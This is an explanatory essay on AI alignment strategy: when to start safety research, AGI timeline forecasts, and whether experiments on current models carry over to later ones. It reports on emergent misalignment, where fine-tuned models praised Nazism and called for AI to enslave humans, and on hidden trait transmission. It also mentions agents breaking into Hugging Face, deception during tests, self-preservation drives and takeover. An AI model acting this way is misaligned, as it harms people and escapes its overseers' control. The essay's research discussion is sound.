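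Ord gave four reasons against waiting. Changing direction does more good the earlier it happens. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Early work can also recruit other people, and he thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning each stage must be complete before the next can begin. A problem with five such stages of two years each takes ten years to solve, so even a thousand researchers who start five years before the deadline will miss it.

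He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. In the expert survey he relied on, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. He therefore recommended that people spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction and building the field, and leave most specialist research until later. Some early technical work would still be worthwhile, to find out whether the risk was credible and to win academic respect.

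The technology then changed much as one would expect from the argument from nearsightedness. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years earlier. Researchers who had tailored a safety method to the leading designs of 2014 would have had to start again, but students trained at that time could have gone on to work on the new models.

Each consideration can favour waiting in some circumstances:

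- **Nearsightedness** favours waiting when the danger is far off and the intervening years will show what it looks like. It gives no reason to wait if the systems will arrive before anyone can see them clearly.
- **Setting a direction** can wait when nobody yet has the information to choose a better one, or when changing course later would be cheap.
- **Building a field** can wait when rapid growth would change its aims or make it collapse, both of which Ord warned about, or when it will grow without help.
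- **Serial depth** is no obstacle to waiting when later researchers can divide the problem among themselves, or when better tools will shorten each stage. Ord was least sure of this consideration, because the examples he knew from business involved lead times of only a couple of years.

Christiano asked whether to prepare for advanced AI that arrives soon and uses foreseeable techniques, or for AI that arrives much later and uses unknown ones. He favoured preparing for the early case, even though he thought it less likely, because today's few researchers may then be most of the people who work on alignment before advanced AI arrives. If it arrives late, a larger and better-informed community will have had many years to work on the problem, and today's contribution will hardly matter.

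A natural argument for starting now is that some research must be done in sequence, so a large future community could not speed it up. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano answers that even completely serial research would only cancel the later community's advantage in numbers, and that it would still have more time, better information and better tools.

Christiano also considers the objection that someone who had followed his advice decades ago would have studied how to control expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which turned out not to be the way forward. He thinks that research would have been a reasonable bet. Given what people knew then, he considers 10% a pessimistic estimate of the chance that such methods would go far beyond human ability, and he thinks even 10% would have been enough to matter a great deal. He also thinks researchers could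 easily make up for a ten-year delay on the more abstract questions. His answer depends heavily on that probability, which nobody can check. It also supports only early work on methods that researchers can try on existing systems and that should keep working as AI improves.

### Tiny probabilities of huge stakes

Some critics suspect that this reasoning could justify anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with something far more valuable. Pascal does not believe him, but however unlikely he thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

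The objection does not defeat the calculation when only people alive today are counted. At most 8 billion lives can be lost, so programme B is worse than A whenever its effect is below 1.25 in a million, whatever its supporters claim. The objection is much stronger when the calculation includes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, because B then needs an effect of only one in a trillion to match A, and no funder can distinguish that from zero.

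Supporters of early work also argue that the catastrophe itself is more likely than one in a million. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes from AI progress more than a 10% chance. In the supporters' view, one in a million is the amount by which a single programme reduces this substantial risk. A thousand similar programmes might lower it by one in a thousand, which would save 8 million lives in expectation.

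People often accept small shares of this sort. A seat belt is very unlikely to save anyone's life on a particular journey, yet wearing one is sensible. But we know how well seat belts work from crash records covering millions of journeys, and no comparable records exist for alignment programmes. A funder can reasonably reject the comparison with the mugger and still suspect that B's one in a million is only a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable probabilities applies fully to that figure.

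### Whether early work helps or harms

Early work might even make a catastrophe more likely. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* suspects that Anthropic and other companies reason that advanced AI could be coming soon, so they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and that they then advance the technology further. The supervision study could backfire in a similar way, since a company that can supervise a more capable model has more reason to release one.

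If programme B has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected value falls from 8,000 lives to 1,600, and to zero if the odds are even.

One reply is that nobody knows the full effects of programme A either. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that most of the consequences of any act lie in a future that nobody can foresee, partly because small acts change which people are born. The 10,000 people whom programme A saves will have descendants, some of whom may do great harm. On this argument, A's remote effects are as unknown as B's. The argument doesn't extend to immediate effects, because A's supporters know that they will save 10,000 people, while B's supporters don't know whether their work will reduce the risk at all.

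A more practical reply is to choose work that is less likely to do harm. Research into whether a danger is real could be useful whatever it finds, and funders can prefer methods that detect faults without also making models more capable. The flexible resources Ord describes (money, skills and political influence) are less likely to be useless later, but people can also use them for a bad plan. Not knowing a project's effects is therefore a much better reason to check how it could backfire than to do nothing, because doing nothing also has effects that nobody can foresee.

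### Claims that nobody can refute

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific claim must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. The claim that a future superhuman system would escape control does not seem to rule out anything we can observe now. If today's models behave well, a believer can answer that they are still too weak to be dangerous. One expert who replied to Field complained that a text about advanced AI contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

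Some of the surrounding claims have dates that people can check. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had moved its dates back and now expected superintelligence around 2034. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, admitted that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

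AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again, bringing Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier still. By November the group was admitting a larger error. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the speed of progress they now inferred from METR's study of Anthropic.

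These forecasters make claims that can be proved wrong, and they change their minds when that happens, but dates that move back and forth within a year are not a firm basis for a budget. Correctly predicting when a system will arrive also does not show that it will be dangerous. The claim that it will be dangerous remains untested until somebody builds the system, as does the claim that people will be able to control it. A funder can at least ask researchers to state in advance what results would make them less worried. Experiments on existing systems can supply some of those results, though how far they apply to later systems is a separate question.

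### When advanced AI might arrive

The timing arguments depend on when these systems will arrive, and forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. Lifland and colleagues wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown. They mean AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. Their main evidence was METR's study, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

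The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects AGI much later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), reports that the panel's median date was 2050 when it answered in April and May.

The two groups forecast different things, but this explains only part of the gap, because they also disagree about the pace of progress. For the panel, AGI must outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Lifland and colleagues also forecast a similarly demanding milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, and give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lee also describes the *State of AI Report 2026*'s prediction of "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define AGI, so its forecast is harder to compare with the other two, and nobody will be able to score it properly.

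There are reasons to discount both ends of the range of forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated it most. In contrast, Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the fast forecasts project, and that the gap is growing. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google.

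The table lists three other estimates from 2026. In late November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimated probability of AGI, according to Inc. Russia.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is to arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
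| Zvi Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*) | November | The same | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" |
| Shane Legg (Inc. Russia) | November | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
| Ord | March | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (Lee) | April and May | AGI, by the panel's definition | Median 2050 |

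If the panel is right, researchers have about 24 years, close to the 25 to 35 years that Ord assumed in 2014. His advice would still largely apply, and a funder could reasonably spend more on training people and choosing a research direction than on methods for particular models.

If such a system arrived in 2027, nearsightedness would hardly matter, because researchers could study models that companies are already building. A student who began a doctorate now would finish too late, as would most research that has to be done in sequence. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align such a system in time, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who once thought the alignment problem unlikely to be relevant soon, now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months on the present course and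 also wants a pause. Slowing the technology is another way to gain time if a remedy takes longer to develop than the warning allows.

Toby Ord thinks that planners should take the whole range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI seriously. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have its effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. For someone who put the chance at 4 in 5, it would keep only 20%. Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that need five years or more. He still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July.

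A reply to Ord's essay on LessWrong agrees with much of it but concludes that most people should concentrate on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord accepts that work on these scenarios is more concrete and more neglected, but still wants a balanced portfolio. The two positions differ more on how much extra weight early arrival deserves than on how likely it is.

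### Why experts disagree about existential risk

Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience to learn the reasons for disagreements like these. About two-thirds of the 111 who replied were academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their knowledge of several technical terms. Field defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

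The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Asked whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale of agreement, while academics averaged 2.93.

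Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both. They may have had other catastrophes in mind. One respondent mentioned slow structural damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew fairly well or well what instrumental convergence is, the theory that systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

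The evidence for that explanation is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the view that people overstate catastrophic risk, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field had his respondents read short texts, some about the dangers of advanced AI, and found no clear change in their views, although a short text is a weak test of how real familiarity might affect them.

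The sample also has problems. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the most interested may have been the most likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. The survey also predates the agent incidents and new forecasts of 2026, so the 42% who thought AGI was too distant to worry about may have changed their minds since.

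## What can experiments on today's systems show about later ones?

Nobody has built a superhuman system, so the supervision study has to use existing models as prototypes. A prototype is a system that may share a failure or a remedy with later, more capable ones, but it is hard to show that it does.

### The prototype argument

Christiano made a well-known version of the argument in November 2016, under the name "prosaic AI alignment". By prosaic AGI he meant a system that could match human behaviour and was built by scaling up known methods, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He expected the main method to be reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a high score, or reward.

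The argument has four steps:

1. Developers may build advanced systems with methods much like today's.
2. If a training method causes a failure in today's systems, it will probably cause a similar failure in advanced ones.
3. Researchers can therefore study the failure now and try out remedies.
4. A remedy that removes the cause should still work, perhaps with changes, when advanced systems arrive.

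Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10% and thought alignment research should probably focus on it more than on anything else. He imagined a powerful reinforcement-learning system running a business for profit. It might undercut its competitors, but it might also manipulate government policy or extort money, because profit is easy to turn into a reward and the owners' other wishes are not. He did not think building such a system would teach anyone how to prevent such behavior, so he saw little to gain by waiting for one.

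A sceptic could object that the right remedy may depend on design details that nobody knows yet. Christiano calculated an upper limit on how much knowing the design would help. Suppose that every possible design needs a completely different remedy, and that the most likely design has a probability of 25%. Researchers who work on that design now have a one in four chance of doing useful work, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most four times as productive. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. But this calculation assumes that researchers can list the possible designs. If the real one is on nobody's list, all their work on particular designs could be useless.

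Other researchers started from the same assumption. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues (2016), already set engineering problems that concerned ordinary machine learning. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI, but the institute still began a project on it. MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* calls it plausible that future general systems will share many qualities with present ones.

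Ten years later, the first step of the argument looks much stronger. Companies still build their most capable systems from neural networks and shape their behavior with reinforcement learning, although large language models came after Christiano's essay. The second step is harder to establish, because two systems trained by the same method can fail in different ways. Researchers can look for failures that ordinary systems already have, train a model to have the failure they fear, or use existing models to imitate a future in which a supervisor oversees a more capable machine.

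### Failures that nobody planned

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made image-recognition networks misclassify pictures by making changes too small for a person to see. The altered pictures, called adversarial examples, could also cause errors in a network trained on different pictures. Nobody had trained the networks to fail this way, so the experiment showed that ordinary training can produce the failure.

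But researchers who look for natural failures can find only those that present systems are capable of. Studying a model that cannot plan several steps ahead will not show them how a skilled planner might deceive people, and the model's good behaviour is little evidence that a better planner would behave well. Waiting for a failure to appear can also allow harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face gave investigators a natural failure to study in a far more capable system, but the break-in harmed another company.

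### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can train a model to fail in a particular way so that they can study the failure before it appears on its own. They call the result a "model organism", after the rats and flies that biologists study in place of people.

The best-known recent example is an unexpected result that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first released the work in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

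The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. It also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. The team asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. About 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The fine-tuned model's answers included calls for AI to enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

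In their control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, since a malicious assistant would hide flaws in someone's program.

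The team also ruled out the possibility that the model misbehaved only because it had lost its ability to refuse. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to accept such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour.

Training data without code can produce the same effect. In another experiment, the team told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, which it often did using 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned other models on the sequences alone. These models also gave misaligned answers, especially when the team formatted the questions like the training examples. Other researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

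The most important result for later systems is that the effect was stronger in more capable models. It was nearly absent in weaker models, appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o, and rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, the newest model in the comparison. A separate group tested chat models from three families, and the rate rose with size in two of them but not in Google's Gemma. This gives some reason to expect the failure in larger models, but the trend is short, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 is still a leading model.

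Researchers disagree about what the fine-tuning changes. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the change as the erosion of safety alignment that a model already had. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to be helpful and safe, and so had no such alignment to lose. Their figures for the base model are rough, though, because it answered every question with code, and they had trouble telling insecure code from malicious answers.

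A second explanation is that models contain internal features that drive many types of bad behaviour at once. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger during training on insecure code and then activated on unrelated questions. Other groups raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers by adding such a feature to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. This is good evidence of a mechanism, because changing the supposed cause changed the behaviour.

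In a follow-up study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers deliberately made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure-code examples, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A company that trains one model on another's output could therefore pass on a fault that inspecting the data would not reveal.

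As a model organism, emergent misalignment shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in normal development. Most of the training sets were at least partly artificial. One group found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause the effect, and few companies would train a model mainly on insecure code by mistake. The same group found that further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced the effect. Betley and colleagues also warn that answers to their eight questions may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice.

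### Weak-to-strong generalization

A model organism does not help much in studying the relation between a human supervisor and a more capable machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, imitated that relation by using a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model, which they called the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this last score the strong ceiling, and measured success by the performance gap recovered:

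performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, then (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A result of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

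The measure is relative, so a student can get a high value and still perform poorly. In the same example, a student that scored 76 would recover 80% of the gap but still get about a quarter of its answers wrong. Researchers also need correct answers to calculate the measure, and nobody will have those for a task that only a superhuman system can do.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended heavily on the task.

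| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions with two possible answers, from 22 data sets | About half when a model at GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4 | A confidence term, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some small differences in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
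| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the answers without the preferences, which improved the figure by about 10–20% |

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the large model already learned a good deal about the task in its original training, so the weak labels only have to bring this ability out. The confidence term in the table rewards the student for keeping its high-confidence answers, even when they differ from the supervisor's labels.

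The task in the last row is the closest to real alignment work, because developers train chatbots with reward models, which predict the answers people would prefer. The students recovered least on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They also listed several ways in which their experiment differs from the real case. One is that a future model trained on huge amounts of human writing will be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. If people then train it on their own labels, it may learn to give the answer its supervisor would give, even when it could give a better one. The student models in the experiment had no such practice at predicting their small supervisors, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. The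 experiment may therefore make supervision look easier than it will be.

Another difference is that the student models' original training data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks. A superhuman model will have no superhuman examples to learn from, so its best abilities may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models, using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. They also noted that human supervisors may make different types of mistakes than small models do, and that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman systems. As a further check, they suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models.

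Later theoretical work makes the problem of imitation look more serious. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews earlier work in which the student surpasses its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, and improves more as the mismatch between the two models grows. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) reports a related result: the student's performance gradually approaches the supervisor's unless the training method restrains it. Success in the experiment may therefore depend on the student's inability to fit its supervisor's mistakes, and a model that understands people very well might be able to fit theirs.

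Training on a weak model's output can also reduce the strong model's abilities, according to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a method meant to avoid this. It estimates whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly. If so, it trains the model on its own answer, and otherwise it can use the weak model's label. This worked better than always using weak labels.

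The selective method and the confidence term both let the student override its supervisor's answers. This helps when the student disagrees because it has more knowledge, but it could be dangerous if a future system disagreed because it had different aims. The experiments cannot distinguish these cases because they only measure accuracy on tasks with known answers.

Human supervisors could also label only the tasks they understand, and would have to hope that the training carried over to the rest. Two follow-ups deal with this difference between the labeled tasks and the others. The method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines several weak supervisors and adjusts the weight of each during training. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without any information about which one that was.

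*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preferences from data sets they were not trained on, and separates the accuracy lost to the change of data from the accuracy lost to weak supervision. In an invented example, a model scores 80 when trained on correct labels from the new data, 74 when trained on correct labels from the old data, and 73 when trained on weak labels from the old data. The change of data then accounts for six points of the loss and weak supervision for one. In the actual tests, weak supervision lowered accuracy by 1.15 points with plain training, 1.05 with a confidence method, and 0.23 with a method called ANCHOR. Much of the loss that remained with ANCHOR came from the change of data and would have occurred even with perfect labels.

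### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists who test chemicals on animals face a similar problem. They give a substance to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people, because testing it on people would be wrong. The result is useful only if rats resemble people in the ways that matter. But it seems that scientists could confirm this only by knowing how the substance affects people, and then they would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*.

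In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott explains Steel's main example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on crops. It caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People who had eaten more of it got cancer more often, but something else could have explained that. Scientists therefore had to decide which prototype, the rat or the mouse, people resembled.

They did so by comparing individual stages of the process. All three species began to break the poison down in a similar way. At the next stage, mice made it harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, a product of the poison then attached to DNA and caused a particular mutation, and scientists found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better model.

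Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. It avoids the circle because scientists do not have to observe the whole process in people. They only compare the species at the stages most likely to differ in ways that affect the result. Sometimes comparing a late stage is enough, because any important earlier difference would show up there. Trott points out that the example compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, so some of the difference could have come from the dish.

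These scientists could examine human cells and records of human illness, but AI researchers have no part of a superhuman system to examine. They can still compare existing models and ask which stages of the process developers are likely to change.

Emergent misalignment does fairly well on this test, because researchers have found an internal feature that seems to cause it and can look for the same feature in each new model. Weak-to-strong generalization does worse. Future systems are most likely to differ from today's in their ability to predict their supervisors' mistakes, and that difference would make the remedy less effective.

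### Steinhardt, Ruthenis and Gauthier on transfer

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2022 that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far, even when systems gain new kinds of ability as they grow. His first case was the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples. After its discovery, developers began to train networks on huge general data sets, and models learned to pick up a task from a few examples. As far as he knew, every neural network was still vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples was the main partial remedy for all of them.

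His second example was data efficiency. From about 2016, researchers found that networks with general training needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more general training reduced the number further. Taken to its extreme, this finding implied that models would learn from only a handful of examples, as they later did.

Steinhardt also predicted how neural networks would behave in unfamiliar situations. On a scale from 0 (randomly) to 10 (exactly as their designers intended), he put them at about 8, provided that their training was varied and they performed well on it. He thought that they would extend what they had learned in one of a small set of plausible ways. Emergent misalignment supports this idea but shows that the result can be terrible, since a model trained to write insecure code became malicious in general. It does not refute Steinhardt's prediction, because thousands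 of examples of the same fault are not varied training.

He found older evidence in biology. In the twentieth century, a group of biologists studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought such organisms were too simple to teach them much. Their discoveries included enzymes that became the foundation of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod's later work on how bacteria switch genes on and off also applied to more complex organisms. The main findings carried over even though bacteria have one cell each and humans have about 30 trillion.

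A reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that these biologists already knew a lot about people. Aliens who had never seen a human, the reader argued, could study bacteria and conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. Steinhardt had acknowledged that all life has a common ancestry and that neural networks may have less in common, but he thought the reason a finding generalises is often obvious only in hindsight. The objection is a fair warning about systems that nobody has seen, but it is less relevant to the next generation of an existing model, which usually has much in common with the last.

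In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis goes much further than that reader. The essay argues that "AI" covers two classes of system, whatever present training methods produce and systems that can plan, deceive and pursue goals as people do, but with more power. According to Ruthenis, warnings about extinction have always concerned the second class. The essay draws an analogy with gorillas, which are also intelligent, but whose brains would not teach anyone how to win an argument about ethics with a human. Ruthenis thinks anyone who claims that the two classes overlap has to prove it.

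Ruthenis also describes how a safety result could become dangerous. A researcher establishes that current models don't scheme against their developers. Later the researcher changes the design slightly to remove some limit on the models' abilities. The change also removes the property that made them safe, but the researcher still thinks of the new system as a language model, and therefore as safe.

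This is a strong argument for repeating safety tests after every important change, but the wider claim that current models provide almost no evidence about later ones is much weaker. Ruthenis also relies on a prototype, inferring the properties of the dangerous class from its only known example, human beings. One critic pointed out that people also tend to care about others and have not destroyed the world, and raised the extrapolator's circle again by asking what mechanism humans and future AI systems share that would make them dangerous in the same way. Another critic objected to the sharp division into two classes, arguing that what matters is how strongly a system has to pursue goals to reach each level of ability. Language models might have needed goals as strong as a chimpanzee's to be as useful as they are, and it is informative that they did not.

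Ruthenis expected that language models could grow a thousandfold without developing agency, as long as developers kept the same training setup. A reviewer of the essay asked which types of later training would still count as the same setup. Without an answer, even the agents that attacked Hugging Face can't show whether the prediction was wrong, because Ruthenis could say that reinforcement learning had already made them a kind of system the prediction didn't cover.

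The same reviewer thought people should learn from existing systems but made a point in Ruthenis's favour. The theories that predict catastrophe also predict that today's models will behave roughly as well as they do. Suppose a pessimist gave a 90% chance that models this weak would mostly behave well, and an optimist gave 95%. When the models do behave well, the odds shift towards the optimist's view by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. Researchers can learn about later systems from an experiment only if the rival views predict clearly different results, and both views predict that today's chatbots will mostly behave well.

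The computer scientist Jon Gauthier also warned that safety work can become obsolete along with the technology it was meant for. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 horses, and their manure was a growing danger to public health. A sensible engineer would have looked for better ways to remove it, but cars replaced the horses and brought exhaust fumes and new dangers on the road. Collisions were a problem with both, but methods for controlling a runaway horse did not contribute to airbags or traffic lights.

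Gauthier thought that most of the basic features of machine learning could disappear within decades, including reinforcement learning, gradual adjustment of a network's weights, and the separation of training from use. He argued that researchers should therefore ask whether a problem would still exist, and their solution still work, if any one of these disappeared. His argument is stronger for systems decades away than for ones that may arrive in a few years, because companies would probably build those with existing methods.

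### When a result should transfer

Researchers can be more confident that a finding will apply to later systems if they know what causes it and expect the cause to remain. It also helps if the finding has already held across models of different sizes and designs. Adversarial examples persisted through such changes for years before anyone fully understood them. Emergent misalignment appears in several families of models and usually increases with capability. The weak-to-strong results are less consistent, because a larger student recovered more of the performance gap on language questions but less on chess puzzles.

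Remedies must also keep working as systems become more capable. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research plan from MIRI, consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or being unable to think of a particular strategy. Weak-to-strong training may depend on such an inability, if it works because student models find their supervisors' mistakes hard to copy.

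Results also transfer badly if the later system can recognise a test and has a reason to behave differently during it. Steinhardt accepted this limit. He thought nobody could rely on measurements of a deceptive AI much more intelligent than people, and that the aim should be to avoid training one. Experiments on present models could still help by showing which types of training lead towards deception.

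What an experiment shows about later systems depends as much on the situation as on the system tested. Ruthenis's reviewer gave three conditions that make alignment dangerous when they occur together: the goal is too complex to specify easily, the system makes decisions in situations that nobody can simulate well and where a mistake could be catastrophic, and it is capable enough to make such a mistake. The reviewer thought that no existing system met all three. Success with a chatbot, whose mistakes people can usually find and correct, therefore doesn't show that a remedy would work under all three conditions.

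Failures generally carry over to later systems more easily than remedies do. A failure in a prototype shows that a training method can produce it, and it can recur in any one of many ways, while a remedy has to keep working against everything a more capable system can do. Researchers could test whether the supervision study's method still works by repeating the weak-to-strong experiment with students that have first learned to predict their supervisors' mistakes. If those students recovered as much of the gap as before, imitation would be less of a worry. If they recovered almost none of it, the method would be likely to fail with a model that understands people well.

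## How do researchers reason about systems nobody has built?

Experiments can only test systems that exist. The group planning the supervision study also has to guess what later systems will do, because a method for checking an hour of an agent's work might fail on a month of it. Researchers can extrapolate by extending a measured trend into the future, or run a thought experiment, in which they assume a system has certain properties and work out how it would behave.

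### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure to compare models as different as GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, and o3, with one of 110 minutes.

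METR starts with software tasks that a program can score. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person about three seconds. A long one, to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. METR times skilled people on these tasks, and its researchers estimate the length of any task that nobody completed. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

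chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. With a β of 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for it imply, the model would complete about 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

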